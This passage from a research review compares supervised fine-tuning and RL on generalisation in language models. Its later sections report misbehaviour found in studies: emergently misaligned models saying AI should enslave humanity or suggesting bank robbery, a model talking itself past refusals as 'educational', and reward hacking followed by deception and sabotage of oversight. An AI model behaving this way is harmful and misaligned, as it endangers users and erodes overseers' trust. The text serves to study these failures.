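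Chain-of-thought demonstrations gave the models that practice, and accuracy on 11, 12 and 13 rose to 86 per cent for both. The demonstrations also helped with numbers from 14 to 19 and, to a lesser extent, with five cards. In the card game, they got the models to follow the instruction again even without varied prompts, perhaps because the model writes down the value of each card before it calculates. In Sokoban they only partly achieved this, and Llama still solved 32 per cent of the puzzles when answers were scored by the old rule. Combining the demonstrations with varied prompts generally gave the best results in both games.

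### What remains of each claim

The failures in Sokoban under new command names, and in the card game with values of 5 and 7, were mostly failures to follow the changed instruction. The collapse in V-IRL looks like the same problem, because only the names of the turns change, not the skill, but Lin and colleagues did not test that task. The card game with values of 11 to 13 tests both whether the model follows the instruction and whether it can solve the new hands. After answer-only SFT, Llama did not use the new values. Varied prompts corrected this, but Llama still couldn't solve the hands.

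Chu and colleagues' result holds for the conditions they tested, short answers under one unchanging instruction, but their explanation that SFT inherently memorises does not hold. They based it on an extra experiment in which SFT still did worse under the new rule after training on flawed attempts with the checker's messages. That experiment varied the attempts but kept the rule for the face cards fixed. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (2026) also points out that Chu and colleagues' training lacked long chains of thought. A survey, *Supervised Fine-Tuning for Reasoning Large Language Models* (2026), concludes that poor generalisation after SFT may reflect the training conditions rather than an inherent limit.

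Lin and colleagues' claim that SFT can match or exceed RL also needs qualifying. Llama solved only 43 per cent of the training puzzles in their Sokoban RL run, so SFT's lead there is partly due to poor RL training. On five-card hands, Llama did better with RL than with SFT. For each method, they reported the checkpoint with the best average test score, so their results would not show a later decline like the one Chu and colleagues observed. The tables also include no RL run with varied prompts, so they compare the best version of SFT only with the basic version of RL.

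Lin and colleagues made the chain-of-thought demonstrations by training Qwen3-8B with RL on each game, sampling sixteen responses to every prompt and keeping the correct ones. They then used SFT to train the other models to imitate these responses. These models solved hands with numbers absent from their training, which is good evidence against the idea that the SFT loss can only produce memorisation. But this result doesn't show that a developer could have obtained equally good demonstrations without RL. Testing that would require SFT on correct responses collected from Qwen3-8B before its RL training.

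The teacher may also matter because Qwen3-8B is newer than either student and had already learned much about reasoning from larger models. Hou, Zhang and colleagues avoided part of this problem in mathematics by using an RL-trained version of the student as the teacher. Copying a teacher's reasoning helped little with facts, as Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues found with medical codes. Unlike a method of searching for formulas, which a student can copy and apply to a new hand, a method of recall only works on facts the student has already stored.

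### The difficulty of the training examples

Another possible explanation is that the two methods learn from different examples. Lu, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?*, studied models that take in images as well as text. They had the model answer each training example eight times and called the example easy if all the answers were right, hard if all were wrong, and medium otherwise. SFT learns from all the examples, but GRPO learns almost entirely from the medium ones, because the eight answers to an easy or hard example all get the same reward.

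To measure the effect, they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B by SFT on equally large sets of easy, medium and hard examples, using photographs of 100 types of object. Medium and hard examples raised accuracy on similar photographs about equally, from 78.3 per cent to 85.5 and 85.3 per cent respectively. On ImageNet-R, which shows objects in paintings, cartoons and other artistic forms, accuracy rose from 57.3 per cent to 59.4 after training on easy examples and 58.7 after medium ones, but fell to 43.3 after hard ones.

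They then compared SFT on the full data, GRPO on the full data, and SFT on the data with the hard examples removed. ImageNet-A contains photographs chosen because image classifiers tend to get them wrong. The last column also includes two tests of finding a described object in a picture.

| Training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Similar photographs | ImageNet-R | ImageNet-A | Average of four OOD tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
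| SFT, all examples | 93.7 | 49.6 | 39.1 | 57.6 |
| GRPO, all examples | 90.8 | 51.4 | 43.7 | 59.5 |
| SFT, medium only | 92.2 | 55.8 | 42.5 | 60.4 |
| SFT, easy and medium | 91.4 | 55.9 | 44.6 | 62.1 |

Hard examples made up 13.5 per cent of the full photograph set, and a share of 5 per cent was enough to lower accuracy on ImageNet-R by 3.7 points. Lu and colleagues found that these examples produce larger gradients, so a few of them can dominate the updates. Some may be mislabelled or ambiguous, and others may show objects that the model recognised but called by a different name, since the scoring required the exact label.

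The experiment shows that hard examples damage SFT, at least in classification, though the effects were much smaller for finding objects in pictures. It is less certain that RL generalises better because it skips such examples, since GRPO also used the model's own answers and a KL penalty. Filtered SFT did not always beat GRPO. When Lu and colleagues updated all the weights of the 3-billion-parameter model instead of a small added set, GRPO scored 50.6 per cent on ImageNet-R, compared with 45.0 for filtered SFT and 35.0 for ordinary SFT.

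None of these tests changes an instruction, so they can't show whether filtering would have helped in the card game. Removing hard hands would still leave the rule for the face cards unchanged. The result is more relevant to Chu and colleagues' tests with red suits and other cities, which also change only the images.

Filtering also has a drawback when the aim is to teach facts. Gekhman, Yona and colleagues found that training on unknown facts damages known ones, which resembles the harm that hard examples do here. But a question about Aurelius Vance that the model has never answered correctly is hard by Lu and colleagues' definition, so the filter that protects accuracy on unfamiliar images would remove it, and with it the fact the developer wants the model to learn.

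## Transfer from mathematics to other subjects

The card game and navigation tests changed the rules or the images but kept the task the same. A test of more distant transfer trains a model only on mathematics, then evaluates it on chemistry, programming or planning. Because the training includes no chemistry, a higher chemistry score means that the model makes better use of the chemistry it had already learned, or answers in the format the test accepts.

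### The same problems, taught in two ways

In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-14B-Base on 47,000 mathematics problems. For SFT, they used solutions generated by the larger Qwen3-32B and kept only those with the right final answer. They made two versions of this data, one with long exploratory reasoning and one with short, direct solutions. For RL, they used GRPO with 16 rollouts per problem, a reward for correct answers and no KL penalty. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

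| Test | Before training | SFT, long reasoning | SFT, short solutions | RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 32.3 | 53.8 |
| Graduate science (GPQA-Diamond) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 48.7 | 57.7 |
| Programming (LiveCodeBench) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 23.5 | 40.6 |
| Planning (ACPBench) | 10.7 | 68.6 | 69.3 | 65.4 |
| Health-care exams (HeadQA) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 35.0 | 40.2 |
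| Questions about a passage (CoQA) | 10.0 | 1.7 | 5.3 | 28.2 |
| Common sense about time (MC-TACO) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 66.1 | 74.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 41.4 | 70.0 |
| Spotting invented claims (HaluEval) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 3.3 | 40.7 |

RL raised scores in science, programming, planning and health care. Both versions of SFT raised them in science and planning but lowered them in programming and health care. Long-reasoning SFT still raised the average on these four tests from 30.2 per cent to 45.3, because its gain in planning was so large, while RL raised it to 51.0. (The paper prints 60.0 for RL, but the four scores average 51.0.) The methods differed far more on the last four tests, which need little reasoning. RL raised that average from 45.7 to 53.2, while long-reasoning SFT lowered it to 21.1. About three quarters of RL's lead on these tests comes from SFT's losses,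 so it is mostly evidence about how well each method retains existing abilities.

Some of those losses can't reflect lost ability. HaluEval tests whether a model can tell factual text from invented text, so random guessing would score about 50 per cent. A score of 2.3 per cent means that the model mostly failed to give an answer the scoring program could read. Some of the gains are suspect for the same reason. The untrained model scored 10.7 per cent on multiple-choice planning questions, which is below what guessing would usually give, and all three kinds of training raised its score above 65 per cent. This test also distorts the paper's summary measure, which divides a model's average relative gain on other subjects by its gain in mathematics. SFT on short solutions hardly improved mathematics, yet it scores 741 per cent on this measure for other reasoning, compared with 80 per cent for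 RL.

The RL model also trained on far more data than the SFT models. Each model went through the problems about one and a half times, but the RL model generated 16 rollouts per problem, so it learned from about 1.1 million answers, compared with 47,000 for each SFT model.

Huan and colleagues found the same pattern in published models. On tests that need little reasoning, all nine SFT models they list scored lower than the models they started from, while five of the six RL models scored higher. But seven of the nine SFT models started from versions already tuned to follow instructions, which had more to lose, while all the RL models started from base models. In a fairer comparison, both models started from Qwen3-14B-Base and were trained on problems from several subjects. The SFT model's scores again fell and the RL model's rose.

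One example suggests how the losses arise. The researchers asked each model for a resignation email and compared its choice of tokens with the base model's ranking. The RL model's choices differed in rank at 14 places and the SFT model's at 158. Many of the SFT model's differing tokens were words such as "wait", "alternatively" and "hmm". The SFT model had learned to deliberate at length and did so even for a short email.

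### Scores that fall before they rise

This habit may be a temporary stage of SFT. In *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, Ren, Wang and colleagues trained the same base model on 20,480 long solutions, also written by Qwen3-32B, but made eight passes of 80 steps each. They tracked its scores and average answer length.

| Step | Programming, % | Tokens per answer | Graduate science, % | Tokens per answer |
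|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 37.5 | 765 | 41.8 | 1,000 |
| 20 | 14.8 | 14,600 | 28.3 | 23,100 |
| 40 | 37.4 | 22,100 | 39.2 | 19,700 |
| 80 | 43.3 | 18,200 | 49.0 | 16,400 |
| 160 | 48.3 | 15,700 | 52.7 | 12,600 |
| 640 | 55.1 | 12,500 | 63.3 | 9,000 |

Programming accuracy started at 37.5 per cent, fell by more than half within 20 training steps, and ended at 55.1 per cent. Graduate science accuracy rose from 44.1 to 63.3 per cent in the paper's main results, though the step-by-step record gives a slightly lower starting score. Instruction-following accuracy fell from 64.2 to 36.1 per cent, then rose to 68.9 per cent by the end. Accuracy on HaluEval, where the scores of Huan and colleagues' SFT models had collapsed, rose from 54.7 to 72.8 per cent.

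Answer length probably explains much of the dip. The model learned to write long answers before it learned to bring them to a conclusion. At step 20 its science answers averaged 23,100 tokens with a limit of 32,768, so many must have been cut off. By the end of training, its answers were much shorter and more accurate.

Ren and colleagues conclude that some earlier studies stopped SFT too soon. After a single pass through the training data, they also found large gains in mathematics and weak gains or losses elsewhere. But the number of steps can't fully explain the difference between studies. Huan and colleagues' model scored 21.9 per cent on programming after about 138 steps of SFT, while Ren and colleagues' model scored between 43 and 48 per cent on the same benchmark at a similar point in training. The learning-rate schedule, the choice of problems and perhaps a tighter limit on answer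 length may account for the rest of the gap.

The content of the solutions mattered as much as the length of training. The researchers trained the same model on the same problems using solutions with the exploratory reasoning removed, and using human-written solutions, which were short and sometimes skipped steps. They also trained it on Countdown, an arithmetic game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. The last row shows GRPO on the same problems, with as many updates as SFT.

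| Training, Qwen3-14B-Base | AIME 2024 | Programming | Graduate science | Following instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.7 | 37.5 | 44.1 | 64.2 |
| SFT, long solutions | 66.0 | 55.1 | 63.3 | 68.9 |
| SFT, exploratory reasoning removed | 17.0 | 40.3 | 48.3 | 71.7 |
| SFT, human-written solutions | 14.0 | 20.4 | 38.4 | 52.8 |
| SFT, Countdown game | 41.7 | 43.8 | 53.0 | 61.3 |
| RL (GRPO) | 19.7 | 44.0 | 51.2 | 65.9 |

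The Countdown row is the most informative. The game involves no algebra, science or code, but in its worked solutions the solver repeatedly tries a combination, sees that it fails and goes back. SFT on these solutions nearly tripled the score on AIME, a mathematics competition, and beat SFT on real mathematics problems whose solutions lacked this exploratory reasoning. Training with the ordinary SFT loss had transferred a way of searching for an answer from one task to another.

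The human-written solutions hurt performance almost everywhere, which Ren and colleagues attribute to their poor quality. These solutions also differ from the others in origin. Qwen3-32B belongs to the same family as the model being trained, so its text is probably closer to what that model would write.

The student had to be strong enough to benefit. A student with 8 billion weights improved only from 29.1 to 31.0 per cent in programming, though it rose from 39.7 to 48.5 per cent in graduate science. One with 1.7 billion weights became slightly worse even at mathematics, and in one answer it wrote "Let me check 17, 53, 71" dozens of times until it reached the token limit. Size alone was not enough. InternLM2.5-20B is larger than the main model but weaker at mathematics, and training on Countdown raised its score on a standard mathematics test only from 53.7 to 54.5 per cent.

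In Ren and colleagues' comparison, SFT beat RL by a wide margin on mathematics, programming and science, but the RL run was weak. Their RL model scored 19.7 per cent on AIME, while Huan and colleagues' RL model, which started from the same base, reached 55.7 per cent. SFT also benefited from a stronger teacher that its developers had trained with RL. Ren and colleagues don't claim that SFT has a general advantage, and they didn't match the total computation used by the two methods.

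The same training made the model more likely to comply with harmful requests. Before SFT, it gave fully harmful answers to 20.0 per cent of 300 such requests. This rose to 53.7 per cent after SFT on the long solutions, but only to 23.3 per cent after SFT on the same solutions without exploratory reasoning. The long-reasoning model often began with a warning, then its reasoning described the request as "for educational purposes" and it complied. Ren and colleagues suggest that it had learned to work around any obstacle, including its own refusals. They report no such test for their RL models, so it isn't known whether RL on mathematics would have had the same effect.

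### Giving SFT as many answers as RL

Hou, Zhang and colleagues addressed the difference in the amount of data by training Qwen2.5-7B with GRPO on about 17,400 mathematics problems, with eight rollouts each. RL raised the model's average score from 42.7 to 50.9 per cent in mathematics and from 33.8 to 43.8 per cent on twelve tests of general reasoning.

The SFT data were answers to the same problems from two sources, the stronger Qwen3-14B and the model that RL had just produced. With one correct answer per problem, about 15,000 in all, SFT roughly equalled RL in mathematics but lagged in general reasoning, where it scored 34.9 per cent with Qwen3-14B's answers and 38.7 per cent with the RL-trained model's. Training on a mixture of 70 per cent RL-trained model answers and 30 per cent Qwen3-14B answers gave 40.1 per cent.

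The researchers then matched the SFT data to RL in other ways. First, they kept only the roughly 10,000 problems that the model had solved at least once during RL. This shrank the dataset by a third but improved general reasoning. Problems that are too hard for the model may do harm, as the hard photographs did in Lu and colleagues' experiment. Next, they gave each problem as many correct answers as RL had found for it, 39,623 in total, and SFT came close to RL. Finally, they added 98,641 wrong answers, for a total of 138,264, about as many as RL had sampled. Trained on these answers, all from the RL-trained model, SFT scored 43.7 per cent, level with RL. Replacing a tenth of them with answers from Qwen3-14B gave the best result, 44.4 per cent.

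That 0.6-point lead over RL is no larger than the uncertainty from the choice of test questions, and the researchers trained each model only once. When they repeated the comparison on Qwen3-8B-Base, the best mixture was half and half and scored 42.6 per cent against RL's 42.5, so both comparisons support a tie.

RL makes wrong answers less likely, yet imitating them helped, perhaps because most of them had largely correct intermediate steps. When Qwen3-32B graded samples of 10,000 answers, it rated the steps correct or mostly correct in 91 per cent of cases. Replacing about 10,000 wrong answers with correct ones left the score almost unchanged, at 43.4 per cent. Those were only a tenth of the wrong answers, so the result doesn't show how a fully correct set of the same size would have done.

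Three passes over the 39,623 correct answers took nearly as much computation as one pass over the full set but gave worse general reasoning. Ren and colleagues, however, found that repeating a smaller set worked better. With the number of training steps fixed, eight passes over about 2,500 solutions gave 51.7 per cent on programming, compared with 45.4 per cent for one pass over 20,000. The results may differ because the texts were not equally hard to learn. The long solutions Ren and colleagues used were unlike anything the base model wrote, whereas most of the best data here came from a model closely related to the student.

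### Rarely used methods

Hou, Zhang and colleagues think the larger datasets help because they contain more ways of solving a problem. They had Qwen3-32B label the methods in each answer, which gave 138 methods, from modular arithmetic to proof by contradiction. They counted a method as covered if it appeared at least 100 times. The answers sampled during RL covered 137 methods. The RL-trained model's answers covered 101 with one answer per problem and 132 with eight. Part of that rise is automatic, because a method that appears 50 times in the small set will appear about 400 times in a set eight times as large.

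A further experiment removed the rare methods from the training answers. The model's use of such methods on MMLU-Pro, a large multiple-choice test of many subjects, then fell from 550 times to 455, and correct answers that used them fell from 108 to 40. The training data therefore affects which methods a model tries. It is doubtful that this explains much of the model's score. MMLU-Pro has about 12,000 questions, so if the count covers the whole test, a difference of 68 correct answers is about half a percentage point.

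The paper also proves a theorem about a very small network with one attention layer. Each question has $K$ correct answers, each reached by a different method, and the prompt contains a clue to each method. In the SFT data, one method is common and the others are rare. Both SFT and RL learn to answer the training questions, but each test prompt contains a clue to only one method. RL rewards every correct answer equally, so it learns all the methods equally well, and its error is at most of order $1/K^3$ whichever method the test requires. SFT does equally well if that method makes up at least $1/\log K$ of the training answers, but its chance of success is at most one half if the share is $1/K$ or less.

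Some of RL's advantage in the proof comes from its assumptions. The network begins with no preference among the methods, and RL follows the exact average reward, so it never misses a method by chance. In practice, RL pushes the model towards each answer in proportion to that answer's probability, which favours methods that are already common. Sampling more answers from the same model makes a rare method more likely to appear at least once for a given problem, but it doesn't change the method's average share of the answers, and the theorem depends on that share.

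### SFT on the output of an RL-trained model

Three of the twelve tests account for about four fifths of RL's gain in general reasoning, and the base model did very badly on all three. The largest gain was on MMLU-Pro, from 9.2 to 45.7 per cent. The starting score is about what guessing would give, since most questions have ten options. Yet Ren and colleagues tested the same base model on the same benchmark with a different prompt and recorded 34.8 per cent. At least part of the gain therefore seems to come from RL teaching the model to answer in a form the test could score.

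The SFT models' failures look similar. After SFT on one Qwen3-14B answer per problem, the model scored 1.1 per cent on MMLU-Pro and 0.8 per cent on a variant of it, far below chance. Leaving out these two tests changes the comparison considerably. On the other ten, the average was 37.5 per cent before training, 41.7 after SFT on Qwen3-14B's answers, 43.2 after SFT on the RL-trained model's answers, 44.5 with the 70–30 mixture and 44.7 after RL. SFT on about 15,000 well-chosen answers had almost matched RL on these tests, and much of what the larger datasets corrected may have been the form of the answers.

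The source of the answers is a more serious problem for the conclusion. SFT on 138,264 answers from Qwen3-14B alone scored 36.7 per cent, less than three points above the untrained model. The successful SFT runs used the same number of answers, but theirs came from a model trained with RL. The number of answers therefore can't explain the result by itself, and SFT equalled RL only by learning from an RL-trained model's answers. The matched budget also leaves out the roughly 139,000 rollouts used to train that model.

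Two explanations remain. RL may have discovered a better way of reasoning, which SFT then copied. Alternatively, the RL-trained model may be a good teacher because it started from the same base model as the student and still writes much like it. Training on the same number of correct answers from the base model, sampled before any RL, could separate these explanations, but Hou, Zhang and colleagues don't report this experiment. In Zhang, Kaniselvan and colleagues' study of factual recall, rejection fine-tuning on the model's own freshly sampled answers scored within one question of GRPO without any RL-trained teacher. This favours the second explanation for recall, though not necessarily for reasoning.

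Training on Qwen3-14B's answers may also have failed simply because it ended too early. The researchers made only one training pass through the data, at a fifth of Ren and colleagues' learning rate, so a weaker student learning an unfamiliar style could still have been in the dip. In Ren and colleagues' experiments, answers from a larger model worked well when the student was strong and the training long enough, which shows that a student needn't learn from an RL-trained version of itself.

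The matched experiment shows that training with the SFT loss can teach a model reasoning that transfers to other subjects. A developer still needs RL, though, because someone must first produce the answers to train on.

### New reasoning or more reliable reasoning

RL may not have discovered anything for SFT to copy. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared base models with versions trained by RL with verifiable rewards (RLVR) in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. The RL models did better with one attempt per problem, but the base models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion weights solved about 9 per cent more of the problems in 128 attempts than its RL version did.

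RL can raise a model's accuracy on a single attempt while lowering the share of problems it solves when given many attempts. Suppose a base model solves an easy problem 50 per cent of the time and a hard one 2 per cent of the time, and RL changes these rates to 95 per cent and zero. Average accuracy on a single attempt rises from 26 to 47.5 per cent. But with 128 attempts, the base model almost certainly solves the easy problem and has a 92 per cent chance of solving the hard one, while the RL model never solves the hard one.

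A model given many attempts can also reach a correct answer by luck, so Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest problems. In one set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 25 problems that it got right less than 5 per cent of the time, with at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The RL model also solved 25 such problems, with at least one sound solution for 23. They conclude that RL makes a model more efficient at finding solutions it could already produce, but often narrows the range of problems it can solve. SFT on a stronger teacher's solutions widened that range.

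Later work disputes how general this is. According to *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026), Wen and colleagues argue that RL improves the reasoning itself when a correct answer counts only if its steps are valid, while Liu and colleagues argue that longer training on more varied tasks extends what a model can solve. *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026) offers a theorem that reconciles Liu's finding with Yue and colleagues'. Under this theorem, the base model must overtake the RL-trained model if RL lowers the success rate on a dense range of hard problems that the base model rarely solves, but need not do so otherwise. In the example above, the curves would never cross if RL had raised the success rate on the hard problem from 2 to 5 per cent.

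*When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) plausibly traces the losses to problems whose correct solutions are too rare to appear in a small group of rollouts. Training then commits the model to another approach before it has sampled a correct one. The paper's proposed remedy preserves solutions the base model already had but does not find new ones.

A model can also learn to solve new problems while the total number it can solve falls. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) followed individual problems through training. Some that the model had failed in all 256 attempts became solvable, while a growing number of others were no longer solved. Restricting updates to problems with no success in eight rollouts produced a model that solved more problems in 256 attempts than the base model did. This resembles Yang, Zang and colleagues' result on facts,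 where training on questions the model had never answered correctly helped most. *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) also argues that RL can take a model beyond the base model's abilities if a curriculum guides it. However, *RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (2026) finds that RL changed which answers a model gave but not how it internally represented arithmetic errors.

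Part of the disagreement is over the word "new". A long solution can be new even if every step is familiar. Suppose a proof takes 200 steps and the model gets each one right with 90 per cent probability, independently of the others. It would complete the proof less than once in a billion attempts, too rarely for any realistic amount of sampling to find. If practice on shorter problems raises the reliability of each step to 98 per cent, the model completes the proof about once in 57 attempts. The model has then gained an ability as measured by pass@k, even though it could already take every step.

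RL can therefore produce new solutions by making the model more reliable at steps it already knows, provided that some problems are short enough for it to solve and earn a reward at the start. RL can't produce an arbitrary fact, such as the name of Aurelius Vance's deputy, in this way, because the model can't derive the fact from steps it knows.

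## Narrow supervised training that changes behaviour broadly

Training on worked solutions to an arithmetic game can improve a model's mathematics, because the solutions contain a way of reasoning that the model can imitate. SFT on bare input-output pairs, which contain no reasoning, can also have effects beyond the training task. After such training, models' answers have included rules that no training example mentioned, and the models have behaved differently on subjects far from the training data.

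### Rules inferred from inputs and outputs

Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, fine-tuned GPT-3.5 to predict what short Python programs would print. The programs applied functions with meaningless six-letter names to numbers from −99 to 98. There were 19 functions, such as $x-1$, $x+14$ and division by 3 with rounding down. The researchers then asked the model to define each function. No training example contained a definition, but the model correctly defined $x-1$ about 65 per cent of the time. In a separate run, it also did well on functions with large constants, such as $x+883$.

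The ability was unreliable. The model never correctly defined $x+5$, often answering $x+1$, $x+2$ or $x+3$ instead. It had apparently learned that the function adds a small number but could not specify the number. It also did poorly on functions that both multiply and add.

The model could also invert functions, finding the input from the output, although training had always given the input first. Models trained on facts about invented celebrities fail at this reversal. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that functions are different because they follow simple rules, and because the model had already learned how to invert functions in pretraining. A model that has identified a function as $x-1$ can invert it by adding 1. Knowing that Daphne Barrington directed a film gives no comparable procedure for getting from the film to her name.

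The functions were one of five tasks, all with the hidden information spread over many examples.

| Task | A training example | What the model had to infer | Result for GPT-3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Locations | "City 50337" is 16,900 km from Sydney | City 50337 is Paris | Named the right city 56% of the time |
| Functions | The function gives 6 for 19 | It divides by 3 and rounds down | From about 65% for $x-1$ to zero for $x+5$ |
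| Coins | One flip of a named coin | How often the coin lands heads | Low accuracy, but answers differed between biases of 0.7 and 0.8 in 22 of 24 models |
| Two unnamed functions | Three inputs and outputs from one of the two | Which two functions are in use | Poor, but better than guessing |
| Parity | Whether the sum of three hidden values is odd | Each value, 0 or 1 | 80% probability on the right value |

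In the locations task, the model also gave the right answer a probability of 57 per cent when choosing a typical food of the unnamed city's country from a list. It had linked the code name to what it already knew about the city. But it learned slowly, training on about 5,000 noisy distances and directions for each city, when three exact distances are enough to fix a point on the globe.

GPT-3.5 did worse on all five tasks when it had up to 200 training examples in its prompt and could not reason in writing than when it was fine-tuned. Fine-tuning used thousands of relevant examples, so the comparison is uneven, but going from 10 to 200 examples in the prompt hardly helped. The results may also understate what newer models can infer, since both models tested are old and GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 on each of the four tasks that both attempted. Lampinen and colleagues found the opposite with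 documents, which models used more flexibly when they were in the prompt than after training on them.

Later experiments found that models could use the same ability to describe their own behaviour. Models trained to choose the riskier of two options, with neither option labelled as riskier, could report that they were inclined to take risks. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* (2026) cites another example, in which models trained on insecure code could state that their code was insecure. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) groups this self-description with the inference of hidden values, because in both cases the model finds a pattern across many separate examples.

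Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, studied what such training changes inside Gemma 3 12B. They trained a small set of added weights in a single layer and found that these shifted the model's activations in almost the same direction whatever the text. When they instead trained only a fixed vector and added it to the activations, it worked about as well on the test questions about risk, functions and cities. They suggest that the model already represented the concept, and that training pushed its activations towards it.

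The explanation is incomplete. For functions and cities, repeated training runs produced quite different vectors, and these were little like the difference between the activations for a code name and for the function or city it stood for. With added weights trained in every layer, the model predicted outputs and distances but could hardly answer the other questions. The choice of which weights to change can therefore affect whether SFT produces a usable rule or only correct outputs.

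Models also infer one rule from training more easily than they learn to infer rules in general. *MatheMagic* (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B to work out altered mathematical operations from eight examples in the prompt. Training on all but one of the operations seldom helped with the one left out, and only when its rule was very simple. In one case, accuracy fell by 25.5 per cent.

### Insecure code and harmful answers

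Fine-tuning a model on a narrow task can change its behaviour broadly, even when nobody intends it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for Python code, each answered with code that contained a security flaw. The trained model wrote insecure code more than 80 per cent of the time. It also gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, which the researchers called emergent misalignment. For example, when asked for philosophical thoughts, it replied that AI should enslave humanity. According to Nature Asia's summary of the version published in *Nature* in January 2026, the trained model gave such answers to a selected set of questions about 20 per cent of the time, while the original model never did.

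That rate comes from eight questions that the researchers chose afterwards because the answers were interesting. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (Schreiber and Goldstein, 2026) points out that the rate was 6 per cent on 48 questions fixed in advance. The effect was still real, and two controls show that fine-tuning on code as such did not cause it. *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025) recounts that models trained on secure code did not become misaligned, and neither did models trained on insecure code when the prompt gave the user a legitimate educational reason to want it.

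Fine-tuning on subjects other than code can also cause broad misalignment. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, had GPT-4o write good and bad answers to questions in eight fields, including health, law, car maintenance and mathematics. They then fine-tuned GPT-4o on each set. Training on bad answers in any of the fields led to misalignment outside that field, while training on good answers did not. When asked for ways to make money quickly, a model trained on wrong advice about car maintenance suggested robbing a bank and starting a Ponzi scheme. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice.

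Researchers disagree about how common the effect is. Schreiber and Goldstein trained GPT-4o and 12 open models on insecure code, and trained each on secure code for comparison. GPT-4o again became misaligned. Of the open models, only DeepSeek-V3.1 and Qwen3-235B, two of the largest, became misaligned in both of their training runs, and three more did in one of two. The misalignment appeared late in training. At the last checkpoint before it became statistically significant, the models had on average learned 93 per cent of the coding task. A small effect could have gone undetected earlier, but the models had clearly learned most of the task before most of the misalignment appeared.

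The composition of the training data also matters. *Activation Oracles* (2025) describes six models trained on an even mix of harmful advice and ordinary conversations. Only one became clearly misaligned, at a rate of 18 per cent. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), Rao, Gong and colleagues found that about 40 examples of sound financial advice seemed to correct a misaligned model, but the sound answers were much longer than the harmful ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, the rapid recovery largely disappeared.

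### The same effect from reward

RL can also cause broad misalignment, which suggests that the effect does not depend on imitating supplied answers. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues used RL to train o3-mini, a reasoning model, and a version of it that had received no safety training. In code, health, law and car maintenance, one grader rewarded inaccurate answers and another rewarded accurate ones. Rewarding inaccurate answers made the models increasingly misaligned in several of these fields. Some models began to mention a "bad boy persona" in their chain of thought.

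In SFT on bad advice, the model copies thousands of words from a model that was told to be wrong, and it might pick up a harmful character from the wording. A reward contains no wording to copy, so Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues conclude that general misalignment must be "easy to specify", probably because the model already represents it.

RL had a stronger effect on the version without safety training, whereas safety training made no clear difference to the effect of SFT on GPT-4o. One would expect this, because RL, unlike SFT, can only reinforce answers the model already gives.

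RL can even have a stronger effect than SFT. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (Puri and Prakash, 2026) reports that Jørgenvåg and colleagues (2026) found more misalignment after GRPO than after SFT on the same number of samples. GRPO needed a short round of SFT first, as RL did in Chu and colleagues' experiments.

Results for reward hacking are less consistent. MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) found that a model trained to exploit flaws in real coding tasks also became deceptive and sabotaged other work. But the training included synthetic documents as well as RL, so the study does not isolate the effect of the reward. Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues saw more deception and sabotage of oversight after reward hacking, but no broad misalignment. *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* reports a case in which a model learned reward hacking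 through RL alone without becoming severely misaligned.

Puri and Prakash compared SFT and DPO on the same 1,000 pairs of harmful and sound advice from a single field. Which method generalised further depended on whether the models were tested on ranking answers or writing them. Before training, Llama 3.1 8B gave the harmful answer the higher probability in 24.8 per cent of test pairs from eight fields. SFT on the harmful answers raised this to between 54 and 56 per cent, and DPO on the pairs raised it to between 67 and 71 per cent. When the models wrote their own answers to Betley and colleagues' open-ended questions, the SFT models gave harmful answers between 1.2 and 8 per cent of the time, while the DPO models gave none in 800.

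The pairs had the largest effect on reward models, which score answers during RL. A reward model built on Llama 3.1 8B never preferred the harmful answer before the same training, but afterwards it preferred that answer in 86 to 97 per cent of pairs from fields outside its training data. Puri and Prakash did not test whether such a reward model would corrupt a language model trained with it.

### Why a trait spreads and a fact does not

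These results seem to conflict with the failures of SFT on facts, but the training data differ in how far a learner can compress them. The function inputs from −99 to 98 make 198 cases. If each output were an arbitrary number out of 198 possible ones, a list of them would take

$$198\,\log_2 198 \approx 1{,}511 \text{ bits}.$$

If the outputs follow one of a thousand familiar functions, about 10 bits are enough to identify the function. Those 10 bits also determine the output for an input of 500, which the training data never included. SFT can favour learning such a rule because it lowers the loss on every example at once, but arbitrary facts such as birthdays have no rule to learn.

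A trait can compress the data in the same way. Thousands of insecure programs have little in common as code, but a malicious assistant would write all of them. This would also explain the educational control, because an assistant helping with a security lesson would write the same flawed code without malice. *Generalization to Political Beliefs from Fine-Tuning on Sports Team Preferences* describes another experiment, in which a model trained to give 19th-century bird names began to behave in general as if it lived in that century, a single change that accounts for all the names.

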